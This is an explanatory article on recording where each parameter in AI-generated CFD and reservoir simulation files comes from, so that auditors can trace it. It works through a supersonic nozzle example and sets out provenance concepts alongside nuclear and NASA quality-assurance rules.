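# Traceability of AI-Generated Engineering Parameters: Linking Each Simulation Value to a Source for Industrial Audit

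## Simulation configuration files, the agents that write them, and what an audit checks

When building a physical system or measuring it directly would cost too much, engineers use computer simulation to predict how it will behave. The simulation program takes its instructions from configuration files, which are text files that specify the material, the starting state, the equations and the method for solving them. Each value or named choice that the program reads from these files is a parameter. Since about 2024, researchers have been building systems in which a language model writes the files from a request in ordinary English.

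Traceability means that a person can start from one value in a finished simulation file and find its source. An engineer who typed in a viscosity by hand can usually recall the handbook it came from, but when a language model writes the file, there is no such memory to consult. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes one of the newest systems that use a language model to write these files, and notes that the files the model returns do not identify the origin of the values it wrote. This matters most when someone outside the project, such as a regulator, has to rely on the result.

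### What a simulation needs before it can run

Most of the published experiments use OpenFOAM, an open-source package for computational fluid dynamics (CFD), the numerical calculation of how liquids and gases flow. A CFD program divides a space into a mesh of small cells and solves the equations of fluid motion across them. An OpenFOAM case is a folder of plain text files, and OpenFOAM's *Case structure* page lists three directories inside it.

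The first directory, 0, is named for time zero. It holds one file per physical quantity (0/U for velocity, 0/p for pressure), and each file gives the starting values inside the domain and a rule for every boundary. According to CFD Direct's *4.1 File structure of OpenFOAM cases*, these files are required even for a steady flow, where the final answer should not depend on the starting values. The second directory, constant, holds the mesh and the fluid properties. The third, system, holds three files that every run needs: controlDict for timing and output, fvSchemes for the approximations that turn the equations into algebraic ones, and fvSolution for the routines that solve those algebraic equations.

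The parameters in these files fall into five kinds.

- Physical properties describe the material, for example its viscosity or heat capacity.
- Initial and boundary conditions describe the particular situation: how fast the gas enters, how hot the wall is.
- Model choices select the equations. The main one in many flows is the turbulence model, a set of extra equations that stands in for eddies too small for the mesh to capture.
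- Numerical settings govern the approximation and the solving, such as the error at which an iterative routine may stop.
- Run control covers the end time, the time step and how often the program saves its output.

A setting's kind does not always match its folder. The solver name, for example, is a model choice, but it is usually in controlDict with the end time. *PhyNiKCE* (Fan, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an OpenFOAM agent, sorts the files into four types and groups turbulence models with physical properties. Keeping those two separate helps with tracing values, because a laboratory can measure the viscosity of air but not which turbulence model is right.

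GEOS, a simulator for flow and deformation underground, packages the same content in XML files that its users call decks. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) prints one in two parts, 172 and 61 lines long. The first part declares physics, materials and boundary conditions; the second adds the mesh, the geometry and the timeline of events. One block in the first part contains both a temperature of 300, which describes the rock, and, a few lines below, a solver tolerance of one in a million, which applies to the arithmetic. Files for oil and gas reservoirs also include the operating schedule of the wells, according to *Subsurface Model Programming* (2026).

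*CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a set of test problems for language models, reports that a typical OpenFOAM project has 6 to 7 configuration files, with about 300 to 600 lines in all. Many of those lines are headers and brackets, so the number of real decisions is smaller, but it is still far larger than the number of facts in a request. The benchmark's requests are fairly detailed, giving the geometry, boundary conditions, relevant fluid properties, turbulence model, time step and exact solver. Even so, they leave most of fvSchemes and fvSolution open, and those settings have to come from somewhere else.

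### A nozzle as the running example

Fan and colleagues' tests of their agent included air flowing through a de Laval nozzle, a duct that narrows to a throat and then widens, as in a rocket engine. One set-up uses the solver sonicFoam, the k-epsilon turbulence model and a pressure ratio of 2.3. It is a convenient example because it is small but still contains every difficulty.

sonicFoam is the OpenFOAM program for gas moving near or above the speed of sound, where the density changes along with the pressure. The k-epsilon model adds two equations to it. One tracks k, the kinetic energy held in turbulent eddies per kilogram of gas; the other tracks epsilon, the rate at which that energy turns into heat. The pressure ratio compares the total pressure at the inlet (the pressure the gas would have if it came to rest without losses) with the pressure of the surroundings. For air, any ratio above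 about 1.89 is enough to bring the flow to the speed of sound at the throat, so at 2.3 part of the nozzle runs supersonic.

A file set for this case might contain the following five values, among others. They are illustrative, and the first and third follow from short calculations.

| Parameter | Value | Kind | File |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet total pressure | 233,048 Pa | Boundary condition | 0/p |
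| Heat-capacity ratio | 1.4 | Physical property | 0/p |
| Inlet turbulence energy k | 37.5 m²/s² | Boundary condition | 0/k |
| Relative solver tolerance | 0.01 | Numerical setting | system/fvSolution |
| Scheme for the transport of epsilon | Gauss upwind | Numerical setting | system/fvSchemes |

The total pressure is 2.3 × 101,325 Pa. The ratio of 2.3 comes from the request, but 101,325 Pa is the standard atmospheric pressure at sea level, which the request may never have mentioned. If the surrounding pressure were 95,000 Pa, the same ratio would give a total pressure of 218,500 Pa.

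The heat-capacity ratio (heat capacity at constant pressure divided by heat capacity at constant volume) is close to 1.4 for air at ordinary temperatures. Fan and colleagues point out that OpenFOAM's total-pressure condition needs only the pressure when the flow has constant density, but in a compressible flow it also needs this ratio to convert total pressure into the actual pressure at the inlet. The ratio therefore appears in a boundary file. The gas properties in the constant folder also imply a heat-capacity ratio, and the two values should agree.

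The turbulence energy comes from a standard estimate. If the velocity fluctuates equally in all three directions with typical size u′, then k = 1.5 u′². Engineers write u′ as a share I of the mean speed U, the turbulence intensity, which gives

k = 1.5 (U I)² = 1.5 × (100 × 0.05)² = 37.5 m²/s²

for U = 100 m/s and I = 5%. Both inputs here are assumptions, meaning values that somebody adopts without a source that establishes them for this case. They have leverage, because the formula squares them: an intensity of 1% would give k = 1.5, twenty-five times less.

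The tolerance of 0.01 lets an iterative routine stop once the remaining error in its equations has fallen to 1% of its value at the start of the step. Fan and colleagues print a pressure-solver block with this value; two other blocks in the same paper have 0.1 and 0.05. The last entry, "Gauss upwind", concerns how the flow carries epsilon from cell to cell. "Gauss" means the program adds up what crosses the faces of each cell, and "upwind" means it takes the value at each face from the cell upstream. This method is robust but smears out sharp changes.

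### How an agent produces the files

An agent is a program in which a language model plans, writes files, runs tools and reacts to their output. Agents of different designs work in much the same order, which *Foam-Agent 2.0* (Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues, 2025) describes most explicitly.

The agent first classifies the problem, extracts whatever the user specified in the request and lists the files it will have to write. For the nozzle, this step yields the solver, the turbulence model and the pressure ratio. The agent also needs a mesh, which it either generates or converts from one the user supplies.

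The agent next retrieves documents or example cases and places them in the model's input before the model writes anything. The examples are mostly tutorial cases, which are working set-ups that ship with the simulation program. OpenFOAM has roughly 400. Yue and colleagues convert the tutorials and the query into lists of 1,536 numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meaning get similar lists. They then take the five tutorials nearest to the query and filter those for relevance. Fan and colleagues distrust similarity of wording, so they look cases up by solver, turbulence model, and whether the flow is compressible. For the nozzle, this finds 4 tutorials that use sonicFoam and 83 that use k-epsilon, but nearly all of the k-epsilon tutorials are for constant-density flows.

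A simpler method also works. In *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prompted a general-purpose coding agent to search the tutorial directory for a close match, copy that case and change as little as possible. The model then writes very little of the finished file. Most of the values come from the tutorial and remain because nothing in the request contradicted them.

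Foam-Agent then writes the files in the system folder, followed by those in constant and 0, and finally a script that runs everything. This order follows the dependencies between files: the 0 folder needs a file for epsilon only if the constant folder has selected a turbulence model that uses epsilon. Each time, the model receives all the files it has already written, which helps keep names and values consistent. In the GEOS system of Taverniers and colleagues, by contrast, ordinary code builds the parts for which the developers have written rules, such as calculating the pressure at depth from the fluid's density, and the model writes the rest.

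Finally, the agent runs the simulation and reads the log. If the run crashes, a repair loop starts, in which the model receives the error message and the offending file, proposes an edit and reruns the case. Foam-Agent also gives the model a history of its earlier attempts. PhyNiKCE allows up to 30 rounds. Xiao and colleagues report a typical easy repair. The model had written "perfectGas" in the mixture-type field, where OpenFOAM did not recognize it. The error message listed "pureMixture" as the supported option, so the agent made the substitution and the run continued.

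In the basic form of this loop, the agent stops when the program no longer reports errors. This is a weak test because a run can finish with the wrong geometry or the wrong physical assumption. Newer designs add other tests. *EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores completion separately from numerical soundness and from whether the requested quantities are correct.

Agents of this kind are now used outside benchmarks. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Case-Bundle Operating Model for Coding Agents in OpenFOAM-Based CFD*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to help develop a simulation of fuel injectors. An engineer reviewed the first three geometries, and the agent then applied the same procedure to 137 more. This saves work, but a poor value missed in the first three reviews ends up in all 140 cases. To address this risk, the team kept the configuration, scripts, logs and review notes together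 in one folder so that another engineer could inspect the decisions and rerun the work.

### What an auditor does with a simulation report

An audit is a check of records against stated requirements by someone who did not do the work. The auditor of a simulation gets a report and some or all of the files used to produce it. The report usually concludes that some quantity stays within a limit. Auditors often work from a checklist, and EFCOG's *WP 2020 SAF QA SQA 001 SW Audit Checklist* (2020), written for the US Department of Energy's contractors, standardizes one for suppliers who use or develop software.

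Spent nuclear fuel storage shows what such a reader looks for. The example is a regulator's technical review, which goes further into the physics than many audits but draws on the same records. Companies seeking a license for a storage container must show that the metal tubes around the fuel stay cool enough, normally below 400 °C. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) observes that recent applications have increasingly relied on CFD to show this, and that some designs come out close to the limit. When the margin is a few degrees, one input can determine whether a design meets the limit.

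NRC's *Thermal Evaluation*, a chapter of the plan its reviewers follow, asks the applicant to discuss the basis for the parameters and options in the analysis, and to list and justify the thermal properties of every material. The reviewers assess assumptions and simplifications, and expect electronic copies of the most significant input and output files so that they can run their own calculations. Missing reasons count as a defect even when nobody has shown the number to be wrong. For example, in an older review of a power plant, NRC staff objected that the calculations for a water tank contained many assumptions without justification.

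An auditor must be able to check a simulation file without asking its author. The Hanford Vit Plant, a project in Washington State to turn radioactive waste into glass, requires its suppliers to document calculations, including inputs and assumptions, so that a technically competent person can understand and verify them "without recourse to the originator". Authors change jobs, and a container may stay in service for decades after the analysis. Even when the author is available, an explanation given on request is a recollection, and the auditor needs to check a record. If an agent wrote the file, the engineer who requested it may be unable to offer even a recollection, having never looked at the value.

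In the nozzle case, an auditor with only the files can reconstruct some values more easily than others. The inlet pressure of 233,048 Pa is easy to trace because dividing it by the ratio of 2.3 in the request gives standard atmospheric pressure. The turbulence energy of 37.5 is much harder. A speed of 100 m/s with an intensity of 5% gives that value, but so does 250 m/s with 2% or 50 m/s with 10%, and 0/k doesn't show which pair, if any, the value came from.

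## What counts as the source of a value

The source of a value is what a person or program took or computed it from. A trace link is a record that connects one value to its source precisely enough for another person to find that source. "The OpenFOAM tutorials" would be a poor trace link for the nozzle's solver tolerance of 0.01, because about 400 cases fit that description. It would be enough to give the path of the tutorial file, the OpenFOAM release it came with and the name of the entry.

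### Kinds of source

Taverniers and colleagues list seven possible origins for the values in their GEOS files: the request, inference by the language model, retrieved examples, deterministic rules, simulator defaults, included files and companion data. A deterministic rule is ordinary code that always gives the same output for the same input. The main configuration file reads in included files by name, and companion data are the tables and other data files that come with a case. The table below adds measurements and published standards, and gives an example of each origin that could occur in the nozzle case.

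| Origin | Example | What an auditor can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Pressure ratio of 2.3 | The saved text of the request |
| Retrieved example | "Gauss upwind" for epsilon | The tutorial file, in the right release |
| Deterministic rule | Total pressure from the pressure ratio | The code and its inputs |
| Simulator default | An iteration limit that the file omits | The manual or source code for that release |
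| Included file | Solver settings that several cases share | The file, if somebody kept it |
| Companion data | A table of gas properties | The table, whose numbers have origins of their own |
| Measurement | Air pressure in the test room | The laboratory record and the gauge's calibration certificate |
| Published standard | Standard atmospheric pressure | The document, in the right edition |
| Model inference | Turbulence intensity of 5% | Only the prompt and the output |

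The seven origins on the original list describe how a value got into the file, which often differs from where the value first came from. For example, Fan and colleagues gave their agent the pressure ratio of 2.3, but they had taken it from a 2023 nozzle study by T. Yu and colleagues. Measurements and standards are usually a step or two further back than the listed origin. A chain of links can reasonably stop at a measurement record, a published document or a named person's decision, because an auditor can examine any of these.

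Model inference is the only origin that does not lead back to a source. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, explains that training turns the content of texts into numerical parameters, which by default do not link back to the texts. Even with full access to the model, an auditor could not trace the 5% to a page that recommends it. The saved prompt and output prove only that the model wrote the value. Anyone can look up a simulator default, but few people will, because the value does not appear in the configuration file.

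### Provenance and justification

Provenance is the history of how a value got into the file, and justification is the reason the value is right for this simulation; either can exist without the other.

The standard atmospheric pressure of 101,325 Pa has a well-documented source, but it is the wrong value for a test room well above sea level. Conversely, an engineer can justify a heat-capacity ratio of 1.4 for air from physics, even if a language model wrote the value and nobody knows what the model drew on. Air consists almost entirely of two-atom molecules, which at ordinary temperatures store energy in five independent ways (three of movement and two of rotation), so the ratio is (5 + 2)/5 = 1.4.

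That calculation does not become the source of the value, since the model may never have performed it. Entering "kinetic theory" as the source would therefore be inaccurate. An accurate record would state that the model wrote 1.4 and that a named engineer later checked it against theory.

Under the policy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traceability alone does not guarantee that a measurement result is fit for its purpose, because the uncertainty may be too large. Possolo, Bruce and Watters (2021) reprint the policy in *Metrological Traceability Frequently Asked Questions and NIST Policy*. It also makes the provider of a result responsible for supporting the claim that the result is traceable, and the user responsible for assessing that claim.

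### Other meanings of traceability

An auditor who asks for "traceability" may mean the word in one of its older engineering senses. In measurement science, JCGM's *2.41 metrological traceability*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, defines a result as traceable if written records connect it to a stated reference by an "unbroken chain of calibrations" and account for the uncertainty that each calibration adds. In a nozzle test, the chain might run from the pressure gauge at the inlet to a better gauge in a calibration laboratory, and from there to a national standard. Possolo and colleagues point out that even if NIST itself calibrated the instrument, the provider of the result must document the measurement and describe the chain.

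Most values in a configuration file, such as a solver tolerance, are not measured and so cannot have such a chain. JCGM acknowledges that people also use "traceability" to mean the history of an item, and prefers the full term "metrological traceability" where confusion is possible. The historical sense is the one that fits simulation values. It is close to the definition in ISO 9000, a quality management standard, which is the ability to trace the history, application or location of an object. CEOS's *Traceability*, a glossary page for satellite observation, lists this definition next to the metrological one.

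In requirements traceability, a practice from systems and software engineering, engineers link each requirement to the part of the design that meets it and to the test that confirms this, and they can follow the links in either direction. Starting from the requirements can reveal a missing value, which trace links on values cannot do because each link starts from a value already in the file. For example, *CFD Forge* (2026), a paper on another OpenFOAM agent, gives an ambient pressure of 30 kPa for its nozzle case but notes that the outlet condition does not impose it. A reader who checked the boundary conditions value by value would therefore not find the 30 kPa. Leaving it out can be a sound choice where the gas exits at supersonic speed, because pressure changes outside cannot then travel upstream into the nozzle.

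Reproducibility means that someone else can rerun the simulation and get the same result. Taverniers and colleagues note that the saved input file, mesh, companion files and execution settings are enough to rerun a case with an identical set-up. Rerunning it does not require knowing where its values came from. A file with a turbulence energy of 37.5 runs the same way whether the 5% used to calculate it came from a wind-tunnel measurement or a guess. *CFD Forge* also reports SHA-256 digests for its case files. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if any character changes. A matching digest is strong evidence that the file is the one on record, but it does not show why the inlet total pressure in that file is 200 kPa.

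### Where-, why- and how-provenance

Database researchers have developed a more exact vocabulary for provenance. In slides from 2001, Buneman, Khanna and Tan (*Data Provenance*) warned that provenance typically disappears when people copy, transcribe or transform databases. They also distinguished the provenance of data from that of documents. The same distinction applies to a configuration file, whose edit history can show who last changed the file without showing where any one number came from.

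*Why and Where* (2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance. The where-provenance of a piece of data is the place in the source from which a query extracted it, and its why-provenance is the source data that had some influence on its existence. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) reviews both, along with how-provenance, which describes how the source data were combined.

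In a small example travel database, one table lists agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query for the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat tour returns "BayTours, 415-1200" as one of its rows.

- The where-provenance of the phone number is a single cell, the phone entry for BayTours in the table of agencies.
- The why-provenance of the row also includes the table of tours, because BayTours would not be in the answer without a boat tour. It has two, to Santa Cruz and to Monterey. Either one is sufficient together with the agency's own row, so there are two sets of rows that each explain the answer.
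- The how-provenance is an expression, *a·s + a·m*, in which *a* is the agency's row and *s* and *m* are the two tours. Multiplication joins rows that the query needs together, and addition separates alternatives.

These ideas also apply to the inlet turbulence energy. Suppose the agent computed it as 1.5 × (100 × 0.05)² = 37.5 m²/s². The result has no where-provenance, because where-provenance covers only copied values and the agent calculated this one. (If the agent had copied the number from a tutorial, the where-provenance would be a line in that tutorial's 0/k file, and the speed and intensity would be irrelevant.) The why-provenance is the pair of inputs, a speed of 100 m/s and an intensity of 5%. The 0/k file does not record these inputs, and without them an auditor could not rule out 250 m/s and 2%, which give the same result. The how-provenance is the formula, which an auditor needs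 to repeat the calculation. An agent that forgot the factor of 1.5 would have used the same two inputs but written 25 m²/s².

The same questions apply to each ingredient. The formula has a source, since textbooks derive it, but the 5% may have none. Cheney and colleagues say that when somebody types a constant into a database query, the resulting row has an "empty" lineage, because the row is in the answer but no source data contributed to it. They distinguish this from an undefined lineage, which belongs to a row that is not in the answer. Trace records need a similar distinction, because an auditor can use a recorded finding of "no outside source", whereas a blank field may only mean that nobody looked.

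Engineers were leaving the turbulence energy at the inlet without a source before language models did. *Investigation of Aeroacoustics and In-flight Particle Transport in Thermal Spray Supersonic Jets* (2026) sets it to 0.001 m²/s² and describes its inlet turbulence values as "appropriate for the expected flow conditions". This description shows that somebody judged the value suitable, but gives no basis for it. At the 100 m/s of the nozzle example, 0.001 m²/s² would correspond to a turbulence intensity of about 0.026%, so the difference between this value and 37.5 m²/s² is far too large to be a rounding difference.

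Cheney and colleagues show that two queries can have different where-provenance even if they always return the same answer, because they can copy it from different cells. Likewise, an agent could copy the heat-capacity ratio in 0/p from the request, a tutorial or a handbook, and the file would contain 1.4 each time. An auditor could not identify the source from the number alone.

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) adapts why-provenance to language models in a form that a program can test. Part of the input text is "verifiable provenance" if the same model, given only that part and the same question, returns an equivalent answer. For the nozzle, the model should return 2.3 again when given only the sentence with the pressure ratio. If the model still returns 5% without any of the retrieved text, it did not need that text,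 and model inference is the likely origin. Asking the model to identify its sources is less reliable. When three older models named the sentences behind their answers, those sentences reproduced the answer in only 53% to 74% of cases.

### Four hard cases

A correct value can have a false trace link. Suppose the record attributes the heat-capacity ratio of 1.4 to a paper on water flow that never mentions it. The simulation is unaffected, and an engineer could justify the number in a minute. But if the publisher of the true source later issues a correction and the company searches its records for every simulation that used that source, the search will miss this one.

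Conversely, a trace link can be accurate when the value is wrong, as when a handbook misprints the ratio as 1.04 and the agent copies it. An auditor who only compared values with their sources would accept this link. JCGM likewise notes that metrological traceability does not ensure "an absence of mistakes". The link is still useful because once someone notices the misprint, they can use the link to find the files that contain the wrong value.

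Tutorial values are harder to classify because their provenance can be clear even when the reason for choosing them no longer applies. A tutorial's author may have picked a setting so that the case runs quickly in a classroom, which does not justify using it in a licensing calculation. Fan and colleagues warn that individual tutorials often contain solver settings that suit their author but work badly elsewhere. For fvSolution, their agent therefore counts settings across many tutorials and copies the most common block in full. The source of the tolerance is then the selection rule together with the set of tutorials counted, so a link to any single tutorial would be misleading.

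The worked example combines sonicFoam with k-epsilon, as the nozzle does. A pressure-solver entry appears in 25% of the sonicFoam tutorials and 53% of the k-epsilon tutorials, and the rule keeps the version from the group where the entry is more common. The nozzle's pressure settings therefore come from the k-epsilon group, and so mostly from constant-density flows. This may be harmless for a solver tolerance, but an engineer would want to know where the settings came from, and the finished file doesn't show it.

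Finally, two documents can give different values for the same parameter. Fan and colleagues print two pressure-solver blocks that are identical except for their tolerances, 0.1 and 0.01, and neither value is an error. The source is whichever block the agent used. The other block doesn't make that link false, but it weakens the justification, because "an example uses this value" now supports both numbers. The record should mention the conflict and the reason for the choice, if there was one.

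### The fields of a trace link

A complete trace link has seven fields: the value, its unit, the source and its version, the location within the source, any transformation, who or what chose the value, and whether the value is a fact or an assumption. A value counts as a fact if its source establishes it for this case.

The unit is necessary even where it seems obvious. In one *CFD Forge* case, the inlet pressure of 1 is a normalized quantity, not one pascal. The version matters because software changes. The nozzle simulation in the same paper uses a general program, foamRun, with the shockFluid module, so someone looking for a sonicFoam tutorial in that version could easily find none. For calibrations, JCGM similarly requires the description of a reference to include the time of its use.

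The table shows the completed fields for the five nozzle values. The sources are illustrative, but an agent could use sources of each kind.

| Value and unit | Source and version | Place in source | Transformation | Chosen by | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet total pressure, 233,048 Pa | Request, version 1; ISO 2533:1975, *Standard Atmosphere* | Sentence with the pressure ratio; sea-level pressure | 2.3 × 101,325 Pa, to the nearest pascal | User (ratio); agent's code (surrounding pressure) | Assumption |
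| Heat-capacity ratio, 1.4 (no unit) | Gas-property handbook, 4th edition | Table for dry air, row for 300 K | None | Language model, from a retrieved page | Fact |
| Inlet turbulence energy, 37.5 m²/s² | Turbulence textbook, 2nd edition (formula); no source for 100 m/s or 5% | Equation for k | 1.5 × (100 × 0.05)² | Language model | Assumption |
| Relative solver tolerance, 0.01 (no unit) | OpenFOAM v2312, all k-epsilon tutorials | Pressure blocks in system/fvSolution | Most common block, whole | Agent's code | Assumption |
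| Scheme for epsilon, "Gauss upwind" (no unit) | OpenFOAM v2312, one tutorial, by file path | Entry div(phi,epsilon) in system/fvSchemes | None | Language model, from five examples | Assumption |

Only the heat-capacity ratio counts as a fact. The total pressure does not, even though both of its inputs have excellent sources, because the request did not include the surrounding pressure and a computed value is only as well established as its weakest input. If the user confirms that the air around the nozzle is at 101,325 Pa, the total pressure counts as a fact with no change to its value.

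The tolerance is different because no document could establish it for this particular nozzle. An engineer could rerun the case with 0.001 and find that the results barely change. That would be a good justification, and it belongs in the record next to the trace link, but the source would still be the tutorials.

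## What engineering rules say about the origin of simulation inputs

In their paper on the OpenFOAM agent PhyNiKCE, Fan and colleagues write that in industry "the origin of every simulation parameter must be traceable to meet engineering standards". They give this as a reason to prefer an agent that looks up its examples by fixed rules. The claim is strong, and they don't name a standard. If it were true, an engineer submitting the nozzle simulation would need a source for every setting in the folder, including the solver tolerance of 0.01. Even PhyNiKCE would not meet this requirement, because its library of examples leaves out the files that generate the mesh and split the work between processors.

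The main rules in nuclear power, spaceflight, automated driving, carbon storage and flight software do not require each simulation value to be linked to a source. NQA-1, a nuclear quality standard, comes closest. It requires analysts to document the sources of their design inputs, which are only some of the values in a configuration file. Other rules cover "all" inputs or "each" parameter but impose different duties, such as keeping the files for ten years.

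Whether "must" is binding also depends on who is reading it. A regulation binds everyone within its scope, but a standard published by an engineering society or an agency usually binds a company only when a law, license or contract requires it.

### Appendix B: design control at nuclear plants

The US quality assurance regulation for nuclear plants is Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50), which dates from 1970. Applicants and license holders must apply it to activities that affect safety-related equipment, according to NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance*. CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50* reprints the regulation's eighteen criteria as they stood in August 2026.

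Simulations fall under Criterion III, design control, which covers thermal, hydraulic, stress and accident analyses. The company must verify that a design is adequate, for example through a design review, a simpler calculation by another method, or a test. People other than the original designers must do this, but they may work for the same organization. Criterion XVII requires the company to keep enough records to show how it carried out activities affecting quality, and to be able to retrieve them.

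Neither criterion covers where the inputs to an analysis come from. Appendix B does use the word "traceable", but in Criterion VIII, which concerns physical parts. A plant must be able to connect a part, such as a bolt, to its records, for example by serial number or heat number (which identifies the batch of metal). No sentence in the appendix requires a similar link between the friction coefficient an analyst assigned to that bolt and the source of the value.

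The regulation changed in March 2026, and Criterion III now also covers "functional design criteria", a term from the new Part 53 licensing route. An NRC booklet for engineering inspectors quotes the older wording, which does not include this term. The amendment did not add a requirement to record the sources of inputs.

An auditor working from Appendix B alone would therefore ask for the design control procedure, the calculation, and proof of an independent check. A value without a source could cause a finding even though no specific sentence in Appendix B prohibits it. A checker who cannot tell why the inlet turbulence energy is 37.5 m²/s² will have trouble explaining how they verified the calculation. The effort required also varies with the equipment, since Appendix B requires control "to an extent consistent with their importance to safety".

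### NQA-1: design inputs and their sources

NQA-1, a quality assurance standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), supplies much of the detail that Appendix B leaves out, and the NRC accepts it in its guidance as a way to comply. It binds a company that has committed to it in a license application or a contract. EFCOG compares the 2008, 2009 and 2017 versions, and the rules on documenting an analysis are the same in all three.

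Like the Hanford project's rule for its suppliers, NQA-1 requires that a qualified person can verify a design analysis "without recourse to the originator". It then lists what the documentation must include:

- the objective of the analysis;
- the design inputs and their sources;
- the results of literature searches or other background data;
- the assumptions, with a mark on those that somebody must verify as the design proceeds;
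- the details of any computer calculation, including the type of computer, the program and its revision, the inputs and outputs, evidence that the program has been verified, and the basis for applying it to this physical problem;
- review and approval.

The second item best supports the claim by Fan and colleagues, but it covers only design inputs. In NQA-1 these are, roughly, the criteria, parameters and bases used for the detailed design. The fifth item separately requires a record of the inputs to the computer program but does not mention their sources.

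Suppose the nozzle belonged to a safety-related gas system at a power plant. The pressure ratio of 2.3 and the heat-capacity ratio of 1.4 would be design inputs. The source for the first would be the specification that sets it, and the source for the second would be a handbook. The analyst would list the surrounding pressure of 101,325 Pa and the turbulence intensity of 5% as assumptions, and should mark the surrounding pressure for verification because it can be measured at the site.

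The solver tolerance and the "Gauss upwind" scheme fit best under the computer calculation. The analyst must record them, and keeping the case folder does that, but the text does not literally require a source for either. An auditor could argue that the choice of turbulence model is a basis of the design and needs a source. This argument is weak for the tolerance, because only the calculation depends on it, not the nozzle. But if the tolerance visibly affected the result, a reviewer would need the reason for it in order to verify the analysis without the originator's help.

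NQA-1 does mention "each parameter" in its rules on computer programs. Under the 2017 edition, a company must either accept and control a program before using it for design analysis or independently verify its results each time. In both cases, it must show that the program, or the method used to verify its results, gives correct solutions "within defined limits for each parameter employed". The company must therefore know the range over which the calculation can be trusted. For the nozzle, this might mean comparing sonicFoam with known solutions at pressure ratios from 1.5 to 3. A value of 2.3 would then lie inside the tested range, regardless of who chose it or why.

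In a design review, reviewers must consider whether the inputs were correctly selected and incorporated into the design, whether the assumptions are adequately described and reasonable, and whether the output is reasonable compared with the inputs. A recorded source helps reviewers judge whether an input was correctly selected, but is not enough to establish that it was.

If the originator's supervisor dictated a single design approach, ruled out certain design considerations or established the design inputs, the supervisor may verify the design only if nobody else in the organization is competent to do it. The standard adds that "cursory supervisory reviews" do not satisfy its intent.

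NQA-1 also covers reused designs, which matters for agents that copy from tutorials. A company that has already verified a design under the standard need not verify an identical design again. For each new application, however, it must verify that the earlier design suits the new inputs, and refer to the original verification in its records. A tutorial case has usually never gone through this process, so an agent that copies one has no earlier verification to rely on. In the project that extended an approved set-up from three fuel injectors to 137 more, the new geometries were not identical to the reviewed ones. Under NQA-1, someone would have had to confirm for each new geometry that the inputs still applied.

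### A 2026 proposal for simulations in reactor licensing

The NRC may soon have a rule that deals directly with simulations. On July 1, 2026, it announced a large package of changes to reactor licensing, including an optional new framework for quality assurance (NRC, 2026). The full text, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, includes a proposed section 50.221 on the credibility of models and simulations.

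Adopting section 50.221 would be voluntary. A company that did so would set up a program of verification (checking whether the code solves its equations correctly), validation (checking whether the results match reality) and uncertainty quantification. It would have to evaluate the outcome of this work for each model, considering all relevant uncertainties and errors, including those from numerical approximations, input parameters and modeling assumptions. It would also have to identify the key assumptions. In return, the company could change some of its analysis methods without asking the NRC each time.

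In principle, this would bring all the nozzle's values into the assessment, including the tolerance, which contributes to the numerical error. However, the company must evaluate how a value affects the result, not where the value came from. For a turbulence intensity of 5%, an analyst could run the case at 1% and 10% and report how much the result changes. If the change is small, it matters little that the 5% has no source.

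The depth of review would depend on risk, which the proposal defines as the likelihood that a simulation is wrong or misleading combined with the consequences of relying on it. A company could confirm a low-risk model through its own quality assurance procedures. An outside organization independent of the modeling group could confirm a medium-risk model, and the NRC would have to review and approve a high-risk one. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that the NRC would move from reviewing each simulation toward reviewing the process that establishes its credibility. The company's own records would then matter more, because many simulations would be used without a regulator first looking at their inputs.

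The package also contains Appendix T, a voluntary alternative to Appendix B that ties the amount of quality assurance more explicitly to the safety significance of the equipment. Appendix B would remain for companies that do not choose Appendix T.

None of this was in force by late October 2026. NRC chairman Ho Nieh had told reporters in July that the commission would review a final rule around the end of the year or early in 2027. On October 28, Hale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same executive order. It lets applicants use analyses and test data from reactor demonstration programs of the Departments of Energy and War. This will put more inherited data into license applications, which makes good records of the data's origin more useful.

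### NASA's input pedigree levels

NASA grades the origin of simulation inputs under its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009. The standard first appeared in 2008, after the Columbia accident, and Revision B followed in March 2024. It binds NASA programs and contractors where a program or contract invokes it, and is meant for simulations that support important decisions. The effort required depends on how serious a wrong decision would be and how heavily the decision relies on the simulation.

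The standard breaks credibility into several factors, including input pedigree, and analysts score each one from 0 to 4. In Revision A, from 2016, the levels for input pedigree were roughly as follows.

| Level | State of the input data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Not enough evidence to judge |
| 1 | Some inputs are known and informally traceable |
| 2 | Some inputs are known and formally traceable, with estimated uncertainties |
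| 3 | All inputs are known and traceable to the real system, and the significant ones have acceptable accuracy, precision and uncertainty |
| 4 | All inputs are known and traceable to the real system, and all have acceptable accuracy, precision and uncertainty |

At levels 3 and 4, the standard comes close to what Fan and colleagues describe. But the levels only report how good the inputs are, and a simulation that scores 1 can still comply. The people responsible for the decision then have to judge whether that score is good enough.

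The nozzle would probably score 1. Some of its inputs have formal sources, such as a handbook page, but nobody has estimated their uncertainties. Adding a range to the pressure and the heat-capacity ratio could raise the score to 2. The score could not reach 3 while the turbulence intensity had no source, even if every other input came from a calibrated instrument. A textbook that recommends 5% would not be enough, because level 3 requires a connection to the real system. An engineer would have to measure the turbulence in this nozzle's supply pipe, or in a pipe that represents it well.

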